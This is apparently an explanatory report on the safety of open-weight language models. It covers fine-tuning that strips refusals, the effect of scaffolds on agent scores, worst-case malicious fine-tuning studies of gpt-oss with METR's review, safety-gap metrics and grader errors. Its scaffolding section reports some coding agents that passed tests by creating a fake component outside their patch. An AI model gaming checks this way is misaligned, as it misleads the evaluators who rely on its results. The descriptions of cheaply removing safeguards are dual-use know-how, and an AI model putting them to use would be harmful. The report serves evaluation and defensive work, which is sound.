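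Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no change in the rate of flagged answers in English, so a team that re-tested its model only in English would have missed the problem. Leaving Korean out of the training data did not prevent it. Anyone who adapts a chat model therefore needs to test the finished version in every language its users speak and have people read some of the answers.

Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data partly helps. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added a few dozen of the original model's own refusals, repeated several times, the rise in Korean was smaller, but the model also refused more harmless requests. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, adding safety examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the rate before fine-tuning.

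### Is safety training useless once the weights are public?

Lermen and colleagues concluded that once a developer releases the weights, safety training "does not effectively prevent model misuse". That is right when someone is determined to misuse the model. Casper and colleagues extend the point beyond Llama 2, writing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make this onerous. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to fine-tune one themselves, because others share finished versions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original ones on Hugging Face.

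A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore not rely on its refusals to stop skilled or persistent attackers. It should test what the model can do without refusals, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

Safety training is still useful for open models, because many people who use a downloaded model don't control its weights. If a school runs an open-weight model on its own server, for example, the pupils can send it prompts but can't fine-tune or replace it. If one of them asks how to hurt a classmate, the refusal works much as it would on a closed service. The school could add its own filters, but a small organisation may lack the staff and money to build good ones, and then the model's training is most of the protection it has.

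Safety training also affects what a model produces when nobody is trying to misuse it, as the large gap in toxic output between Llama 2's base and chat versions suggests. People who want help with an email, or who turn to a chatbot when distressed, have no reason to disable training that makes cruel or dangerous replies less likely. For them, the main risk is that fine-tuning will weaken it by accident, which the company running the model can check for and often partly repair.

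The effect of refusals is least certain for people with a passing bad impulse and no technical skill. They may give up when refused, or they may look for an uncensored version and find one within minutes. The experiments on Llama 2-Chat can't settle this because they tested models, not the people who might misuse them. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, makes a general case for layered defences that do not depend too heavily on any single measure (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)). Refusals can be one such layer even if some people get past them.

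These differences affect which refusals are worth training into an open model. Refusals that protect distressed or young users keep most of their value after release, since those users are unlikely to remove them. Refusals meant to stop experts are harder to justify, because these refusals may still block legitimate security work, while a capable attacker can remove them for a few hundred dollars or less.

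## How does scaffolding extend what a model can do?

A scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", changes the input a model receives, what happens to its output and how long it can keep working. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't change the model's weights. Depending on the model and the task, a better scaffold may make no difference or may let the same model solve several times as many problems.

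### The loop

Suppose a library in Sydney finds that some borrowers get overdue notices a day early and asks an agent to fix the problem. The scaffold first puts together the text the model will read: general instructions, descriptions of the tools (for searching, opening and editing files and for running commands) and the library's request. The model continues this text with a sentence or two of reasoning and an action, here a search for the word "overdue". The scaffold runs the search on a copy of the library's code, adds the results to the text and runs the model again.

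The search finds a line that compares today's date with the due date. The model guesses that the comparison is off by one, edits it and runs the program's tests. Two of them fail because books borrowed in the afternoon now get their notices a day late. The model undoes the edit and opens the file that sets the due dates. The program takes the date from a clock set to Greenwich time. At nine in the morning in Sydney, it is still the previous day in Greenwich, so books borrowed in the morning fall due a day too soon. The model switches the program to local time, adds a test for a morning loan, runs all the tests again and submits the change when they pass.

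Researchers often call this cycle of reasoning, action and observation a ReAct loop. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues built one with a few safeguards against wasted effort. When a command fails, the model gets the error message as an ordinary result and can try something else. If it makes the same call five times in a row, the scaffold prompts it to change its approach, and the run ends after eight identical failures.

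The details of a scaffold can determine whether an agent does any work at all. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, 2026) describes a request for a new software feature that was phrased as a question. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered it with advice on using the program. In the scaffold Codex CLI, a reply without a tool call ends the run, so the agent stopped without changing any code. Another scaffold, SWE-agent, adds an explicit instruction to make the change.

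### Memory

Between steps, a model retains only the text that the scaffold feeds back to it. That text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. On a long task, old search results and test logs soon fill the window.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two ways of dealing with this, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. One version of the scaffold showed the model the whole history and stopped when the window was full. The other also saved the whole history, but showed the model shortened copies of older results (in one case 512 characters out of 26,684) and sent reminders when the model was repeating itself. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, the first version solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens,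 they solved 102 and 101, respectively. In the small window, the second version also made about twice as many calls to the model because its runs did not stop early, and the experiment can't separate the effects of shortening and reminders.

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in four other open-weight models. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the history raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Without this management, 78.7% of runs overflowed the smaller window and 8.7% overflowed the larger one. Some versions of the scaffold also stored the removed text so that the model could retrieve it, but the models rarely did, and the option did not improve accuracy.

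Cruder methods can work too. DeepSeek's report on its model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a web research agent that discards its whole search history when its context window is nearly full and starts again from the question.

### Sub-agents

A scaffold can also divide the work among several copies of a model, or among different models. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an arrangement in which a lead agent plans the task, creates sub-agents as needed, gives each one its own instructions and tools, and combines their results. If someone needs three monthly summaries, an example from *MS-Eval* (2026), the lead agent can give each month to a different sub-agent so all three work at once. Each sub-agent starts with a nearly empty context window, so January's figures don't take up space that the agent working on March needs. The drawback is that a sub-agent has only the information the lead agent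 gives it.

The technical report for the open-weight model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compared several such methods on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a web research test whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Summarising the history gave 57.0% accuracy and discarding it gave 66.0%, while a lead agent with sub-agents did best. But accuracy rose with the number of steps each method took, so the sub-agents may have helped mostly by doing more searching.

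### Making several attempts

The simplest way to spend more computing on a task is to run the agent again from the start. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

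1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts (*p* = 0.10) has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (*k* = 10).

But that figure holds only if every task has the same *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.20 for half the tasks and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.10, so a test with one attempt per task would give the same average result in both cases. Ten attempts now solve 89% of the first half and none of the second, or 45% overall. With fifty attempts, the original formula gives over 99%, but the mixed set never gets past 50%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general method, which is to calculate 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for each task and then take the average. When tasks differ in difficulty and *k* is above 1, this always gives a lower result than putting the average *p* into the formula. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that no number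 of attempts will solve a task that is beyond the model's ability.

Real tasks vary a great deal in difficulty. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on a set of very hard web research questions. A single attempt found the right answer 9.3% of the time. At least one of the 16 attempts found it for 38.3% of the questions, compared with the roughly 79% expected if all the questions had been equally hard.

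A model can solve many more problems if it gets repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on software issues from SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per issue, and produced at least one working solution for 56% with 250 attempts per issue. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%.

### Picking the right attempt

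A correct answer among 16 is of little use if the user can't tell which one it is. When Zhao and colleagues had the scaffold submit the answer the model expressed the most confidence in, accuracy was 24.6%, compared with the 38.3% it would have reached by always picking a correct answer when there was one. Correct answers are easier to identify in software tasks because a program can run tests on each attempt and keep one that passes.

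But tests also let some wrong answers through. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that these false passes put a ceiling on accuracy, whatever the computing budget. To see why, suppose that the check accepts every correct answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and that the agent keeps trying until something passes. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is then

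*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.05, this is 69%, and more attempts can't raise it. A stronger model with *p* = 0.50 would reach 95% with the same check. So more attempts can't always make up for a weaker model. When Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by wrong answers that pass the check, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than doing the job well. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three Python projects reviewed patches by AI agents and judged many that had passed the automatic tests not good enough to accept. Some agents pass a test by altering the environment it runs in. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a few agents that couldn't download a software component and made a fake one outside their patch. These solutions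 passed in the agent's own container but failed when the evaluators applied the patch to a clean copy.

### Measured gains on ordinary tasks

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model and sorted them into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding in a narrow sense (programs that structure the model's reasoning), choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared the methods by estimating how many times more computing in training would have given the same improvement. Most methods were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics.

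The survey relied on other people's published results and reports little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test doesn't mean the model has improved at everything, as it might with twenty times more training. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models, so the 2023 figures probably overstate what the same methods would add now.

Gains in web research are still substantial. Discarding old searches raised DeepSeek-V3.2's reported score on BrowseComp from 51.4% to 67.6%. *AgentSwing* (2026) repeated the comparison with somewhat different settings and got 43.5% and 58.0%. The gain was about 15 points both times, though the scores differed by 8 to 10 points between the two reports. Zhao and colleagues combined discarding with a step that checks whether an answer meets every condition in the question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 58.8% to 72.9%.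 On their own harder questions it went from 10.0% to 16.8%, a larger gain in proportion, though the model still failed to answer about five questions in six.

In software repair, the difference scaffolding makes ranges from enormous to almost none. Zarzycki ran four small open-weight models in five scaffolds on the same 413 issues. The table shows how many issues each model solved with each scaffold.

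| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron-Nano-3-30B | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

The same gpt-oss-20b weights solved 66 issues in one scaffold and 2 in another. Qwen solved about as many issues in SWE-agent as in DeepSeek's scaffold, but it solved only 63 of them in both. The Gemma runs and those in DeepSeek's scaffold were done separately, under somewhat different conditions, so comparisons with them are less exact.

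Larger models' scores vary less between scaffolds. Dan and colleagues ran three larger models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference, but GLM-5.3 also varied little on the 51 hardest tasks, solving 43 or 44 in each scaffold. Kimi K3's token use varied more than its accuracy, with twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

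Some published differences between scaffolds may be partly due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models, six of them from developers other than Anthropic, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning one scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best overall, though a few pairings differed reliably. For instance, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a long reply was cut off.

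### Why the gains differ

Scaffolds help most when a model has the ability to do a task but lacks information or stops too early. In web research, for example, a scaffold lets the model look up facts it never learned. Planning can keep a model from stopping early. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, ended 68.6% of its runs without editing any file. When the scaffold made it write a plan and kept that plan in view, the figure fell to 27.8%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. The 550-billion-parameter version rarely stopped early. With a plan, it solved slightly fewer tasks (65.8% compared with 67.8%) but cost about 30% less to run.

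The effect of tools followed a similar pattern. The 30B model solved 25.2% of tasks when it had ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, but 10.2% when it had to do everything through typed commands. The 550B model did better with commands alone, probably because it could combine several operations in one. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion parameters, did much better with the ready-made tools on software repair but somewhat worse with them on command-line tasks.

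A scaffold adds less when training has already taught the model to work in a loop with tools. This may partly explain why OpenAI saw only small gains from scaffolding gpt-oss in its worst-case tests. Such training can also make a model depend on one scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for software repair. The fine-tuned model solved 52.6% of tasks in the scaffold OpenHands but only 8.4% in another scaffold, where the original Qwen3-32B solved 18.4%.

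More steps also do little to help a model with poor judgement. Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, so failing agents had mostly kept going in the wrong direction. In Zarzycki's tests, Codex CLI instructed models to use an editing tool that was missing from their tool list. After an error message, Qwen nearly always tried something else, while gpt-oss-20b tried to call the missing tool again in 91.5% of runs. Choosing between possible actions during a run also helps only if at least one of them is good. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a method that does this raised a 30B model from 63.5% to 71.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but a 4B model only from 38.9% to 40.7%.

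### What this means for evaluators

A low score may reflect the scaffold more than the model. In mini-SWE-agent, gpt-oss-20b repaired almost nothing. That scaffold accepts commands only in the visible part of a reply, and gpt-oss sometimes wrote its reasoning and left the visible part empty, so testing it only there would have understated its ability. Liu and Han cite a starker case from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. Professional evaluators run into this too. According to the change log for Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, upgrading the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Before concluding that a model can't do something, an evaluator should read some transcripts to check that the agent was able to act, and then try a second scaffold.

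Scores from different scaffolds are not comparable. For models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with more than one scaffold, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst entries. Those entries come from different teams and dates, so the scaffold may not explain all of the gap. Still, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on the harder SWE-Bench Pro when they all used the same scaffold. A leaderboard that mixes scaffolds could easily rank such models in the wrong order.

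In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety deals with this by running every model in the same simple scaffold. This is fairer, but the ranking still depends on which scaffold the evaluator picks. In Zarzycki's tests, Nemotron solved more issues than Qwen in mini-SWE-agent but fewer in SWE-agent. A shared scaffold is a reasonable way to compare models, but to estimate the most a single model can do, an evaluator should try several scaffolds and adapt them to the model.

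The evaluator should repeat some runs without changing anything. Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while a test of 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. The evaluator should also report the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9% or 38% on the same hard questions depending on these factors.

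## How do developers test what a modified model could do at worst?

A refusal can hide a model's abilities, just as a poor scaffold can. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to make better use of a web browser, it scored higher than the experts.

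The score of 0 is accurate for someone who uses the model as released and accepts its refusals. It does not measure the knowledge stored in the model, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested only the released versions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) checked what three developers had made public by July 2025. Meta gave no methods or results for its weapons-related tests of Llama, Alibaba had published a brief check of how often Qwen 2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests.

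### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, define the safety gap as a model's dangerous capability without its safeguards minus its dangerous capability with them. They estimate that capability from two measurements. Accuracy, *a*, is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. Compliance, *c*, is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is then

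*a*₁*c*₁ − *a*₀*c*₀

where 1 marks the model without safeguards and 0 the model with them. Multiplying the two measurements means that a model gets a score of zero if it knows everything and refuses everything, or if it answers everything and is always wrong. To keep refusals out of the accuracy figure, the researchers did not wait for a written answer. They looked at which of the four answer letters the model considered most probable.

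They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from less than 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%.

Suppose that compliance goes from 4% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The gap is 0.55 × 0.91, or 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.91, or 0.77, for the large one. The large model has the wider gap because it has more knowledge. With safeguards in place, the two models would score 0.02 and 0.03, so a developer who tested only the released versions would conclude that size made almost no difference. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with size in both families, while most of the original models scored below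 0.05. The main exception was the original 70B Llama, which complied with many more of the dangerous requests than the other original Llamas did.

The researchers acknowledge that two families are not enough to establish a general rule. The measure is also crude. A model that answered every request but knew nothing would still score about 0.25, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. The multiplication assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate the danger. The rise with size is therefore more informative than any single score.

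Developers choose a model's size long before they can run any of these tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises them to estimate the likely gap before training begins. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote the framework together.

### OpenAI's imagined attacker

Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but an attacker could train it to get better at harmful tasks. In a study of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI did both and called the process malicious fine-tuning. The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

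The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data, has good training software and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is far larger than the cost of removing the refusals from the largest Llama 2-Chat, which was less than $200. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. The attacker's computing budget is therefore in the same range, though the $4 million leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. The researchers also used OpenAI's internal training methods, which few attackers could match.

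Most people who might misuse a model have nothing like these resources, but Tse and colleagues point out that they could download a version that a well-equipped team had modified. A test limited to modifications amateurs could make themselves would miss this risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, defines a level called High for each type of risk it tracks. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left that category out of the fine-tuning study because gpt-oss was not close to High in it and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

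They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the fine-tuned model did no better than o3, that would be evidence that it was below High too. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible.

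### Why biology scores rose

The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing requests and to web browsing, so the extra biology training apparently contributed less. Refusals mattered mainly on the long written questions, because most other tests used harmless questions that the released model did not refuse.

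The model remained weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. On one such test, every model scored below 42%, the median for scientists with doctorates. OpenAI also built a test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These procedures were not available online, so a model could not easily look up the answers. No model reached 36.4%, the 80th percentile score in a group of 12 experts.

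The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one other came close.

OpenAI first used R1-0528 as the main open model for comparison, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. While the work was under way, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell, even though the model itself had not changed.

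### Why cybersecurity scores barely moved

To test cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on the easier puzzles, kept the professional ones for the final test, and blocked websites with published solutions. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional puzzles than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. o3 scored higher than both.

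Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped in biology, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss had never refused a request in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, using tools incorrectly and giving up on promising approaches. The original training had already worked on these abilities, and a short course of extra training did little to improve them.

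The researchers tried several other ways to get more out of the model, including imitation of successful solutions by a stronger model and a scaffold that chose among possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again. The usual formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, but a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a modified version, in which the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

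1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, with *m* = *k*ᵅ

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They fitted the formula to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

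The hardest cybersecurity tests were five simulated computer networks in which the model had to carry out a complete multi-step attack. The researchers expected a human professional to solve all five, but every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. OpenAI's model card says that no model solved any network even with hints, but its study says that the zeros applied only to runs without them.

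These results suggest that developers learn the most from worst-case fine-tuning when the released model falls short because it refuses or lacks information it could look up. If the model is limited by its general ability as an agent, its dangerous capability may rise with the next ordinary improvement in agents, without any malicious training.

### What the study could and couldn't establish

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI published the model on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* originally stated in its abstract that the results contributed to the decision to release. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, instead concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

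Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses in their work. They had fairly little specialised training data, and their scaffolds offered only basic tools, without the sub-agents that had improved results in other research. Some scores had margins of error several points wide. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. The researchers also lacked the capacity to fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way or give them the same tools.

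The study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over its open rivals, because gpt-oss received more help than they did. This makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High is less secure, because a better scaffold or more data could have raised its scores. The result shows only how far one strong team got in a limited time, although the researchers treated it as an estimate of the worst case.

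They also warn against judging releases by marginal risk alone. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully report a small added risk, yet the best open model ends up scoring 30 points higher than at the start. The series could pass a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute capability as well, and Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend.

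### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its methods before it finished the study. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. OpenAI wanted suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The first test results METR saw came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, not from gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to how an early draft of the study differed from the published one.

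METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert score, so it alone might decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected it, retested all the models, and added training material that more closely resembled the test.

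METR judged that OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth. The overall count is less clear. METR writes that, according to OpenAI's model card, the company adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's own table add up to 8. In the model card, OpenAI counts all the reviewers' suggestions together and reports acting on 11 of 22, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. METR's 9 may come from that last figure.

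OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, the most important one for outsiders. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides by weighing all the evidence. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The model card calls the 36.4% expert score an "indicative threshold" for one test but doesn't explain how the tests combine into a decision. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures, but not how much better it would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it.

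METR also points out that a biology company with more money than the attacker OpenAI had imagined might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Anyone who downloaded them would start with a model more capable in biology than the one OpenAI had tested.

### Worst-case tests after gpt-oss

Other developers have since run similar tests. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did a worst-case fine-tuning study before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It also tested both models for many kinds of harm and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Besides capability scores, the company considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities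 easier to use, for instance because people can customise it easily. Wallace and colleagues had said their own study left out ease of use. But the decision to release Inkling still depended mainly on comparing it with other open models, so the warning about small steps applies here too.

Worst-case testing has also become a common recommendation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues call such tests necessary and recommend a full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with further protections, they recommend that the developer restrict access or widen it in stages. If the model crosses a red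 line for unacceptable outcomes in a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, they recommend that the developer suspend or postpone the release until it has evaluated the model again. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access through an API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

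The reassuring result for gpt-oss is now well out of date as a guide to what AI can do. In August 2025, OpenAI judged its best released models to be well below High in cybersecurity, though it already treated one product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. By July 2026, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). When it released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was the first to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. These models are closed, but the best open-weight models are only about four months behind on average, so showing that a new open-weight model falls short of o3 now offers little reassurance.

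## How far can results from an uncensored model be trusted?

Researchers test modified models to learn what someone could do with them, but the modification can distort the result in either direction. A model that never refuses looks dangerous even if most of its answers are wrong. Clumsy training can also damage a model, which makes it look safer than a version someone could make with more care.

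### Compliance, correctness and real help

Reports on uncensored models often don't distinguish between how often the model complies with a request, how often its answer is correct, and how often the answer would help someone do harm. An invented example shows how much these rates can differ. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about repairing clocks, and someone removes the refusals. A hundred owners of broken clocks each ask the model for help and try to follow its advice, and a clockmaker checks the answers.

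| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| The model refused | 1 |
| It answered, but incoherently or about something else | 11 |
| It answered with at least one wrong step | 62 |
| It answered correctly, but the owner already had the same advice in a manual | 20 |
| It answered correctly, and the owner made a repair they could not have made otherwise | 6 |

The model complied with 99% of the repair requests, answered 26% correctly and made a difference to 6%. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the safety gap by multiplying compliance by accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but this only partly solves the problem, because picking an answer is easier than writing one. If this model scored 80% on a multiple-choice quiz about clocks, the product would be 79%, about three times the 26% of repair requests it answered correctly.

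Real tests show the same kind of gap. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law. One fine-tuned model listed insults and another made a vague remark about the economy, but the automatic grader counted both as compliance.

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, sent requests for harmful proteins to 32 models and ran computer checks on whether the output resembled what the prompt had asked for. Ten models refused nothing, yet the share of their answers that passed ranged from 0% to 24.4%. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests all scored 1.1% or less, but among the rest, models that refused more often did not tend to score lower. Models that refused some requests tended to be more capable in biology, so more of their remaining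 answers passed. Passing the checks does not show that the output would work in a laboratory.

Real help is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on the person. A correct answer adds nothing for someone who already has the information. It may also be useless to someone who lacks the practical skill to follow it, so researchers have also run a laboratory trial with novices. An expert, though, might spot a wrong step and get some use out of a flawed answer.

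### How graders make mistakes

The simplest grader is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, like the one Lermen and colleagues used. It counts a reply as a refusal if the model apologises and then answers anyway, and as compliance if the model changes the subject or writes nonsense. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a grader of this type and found that it missed most of the unsafe replies and most of the indirect refusals.

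Many studies therefore have another language model grade the replies. In the same work, a model grader agreed closely with a person on 185 replies, with a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that model graders matched human raters on safety only 62% to 71% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model graders are better at spotting open violence than unsafe advice in a field such as finance.

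A grader's errors can affect the original model and the uncensored one differently. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, people checked 500 of a model grader's decisions. The grader caught 183 of the 186 replies that people considered unsafe, but it also flagged 43 of the 314 that they considered safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest something harmless. If the true share of unsafe replies is *t*, a grader with these error rates will report about

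0.98*t* + 0.14(1 − *t*)

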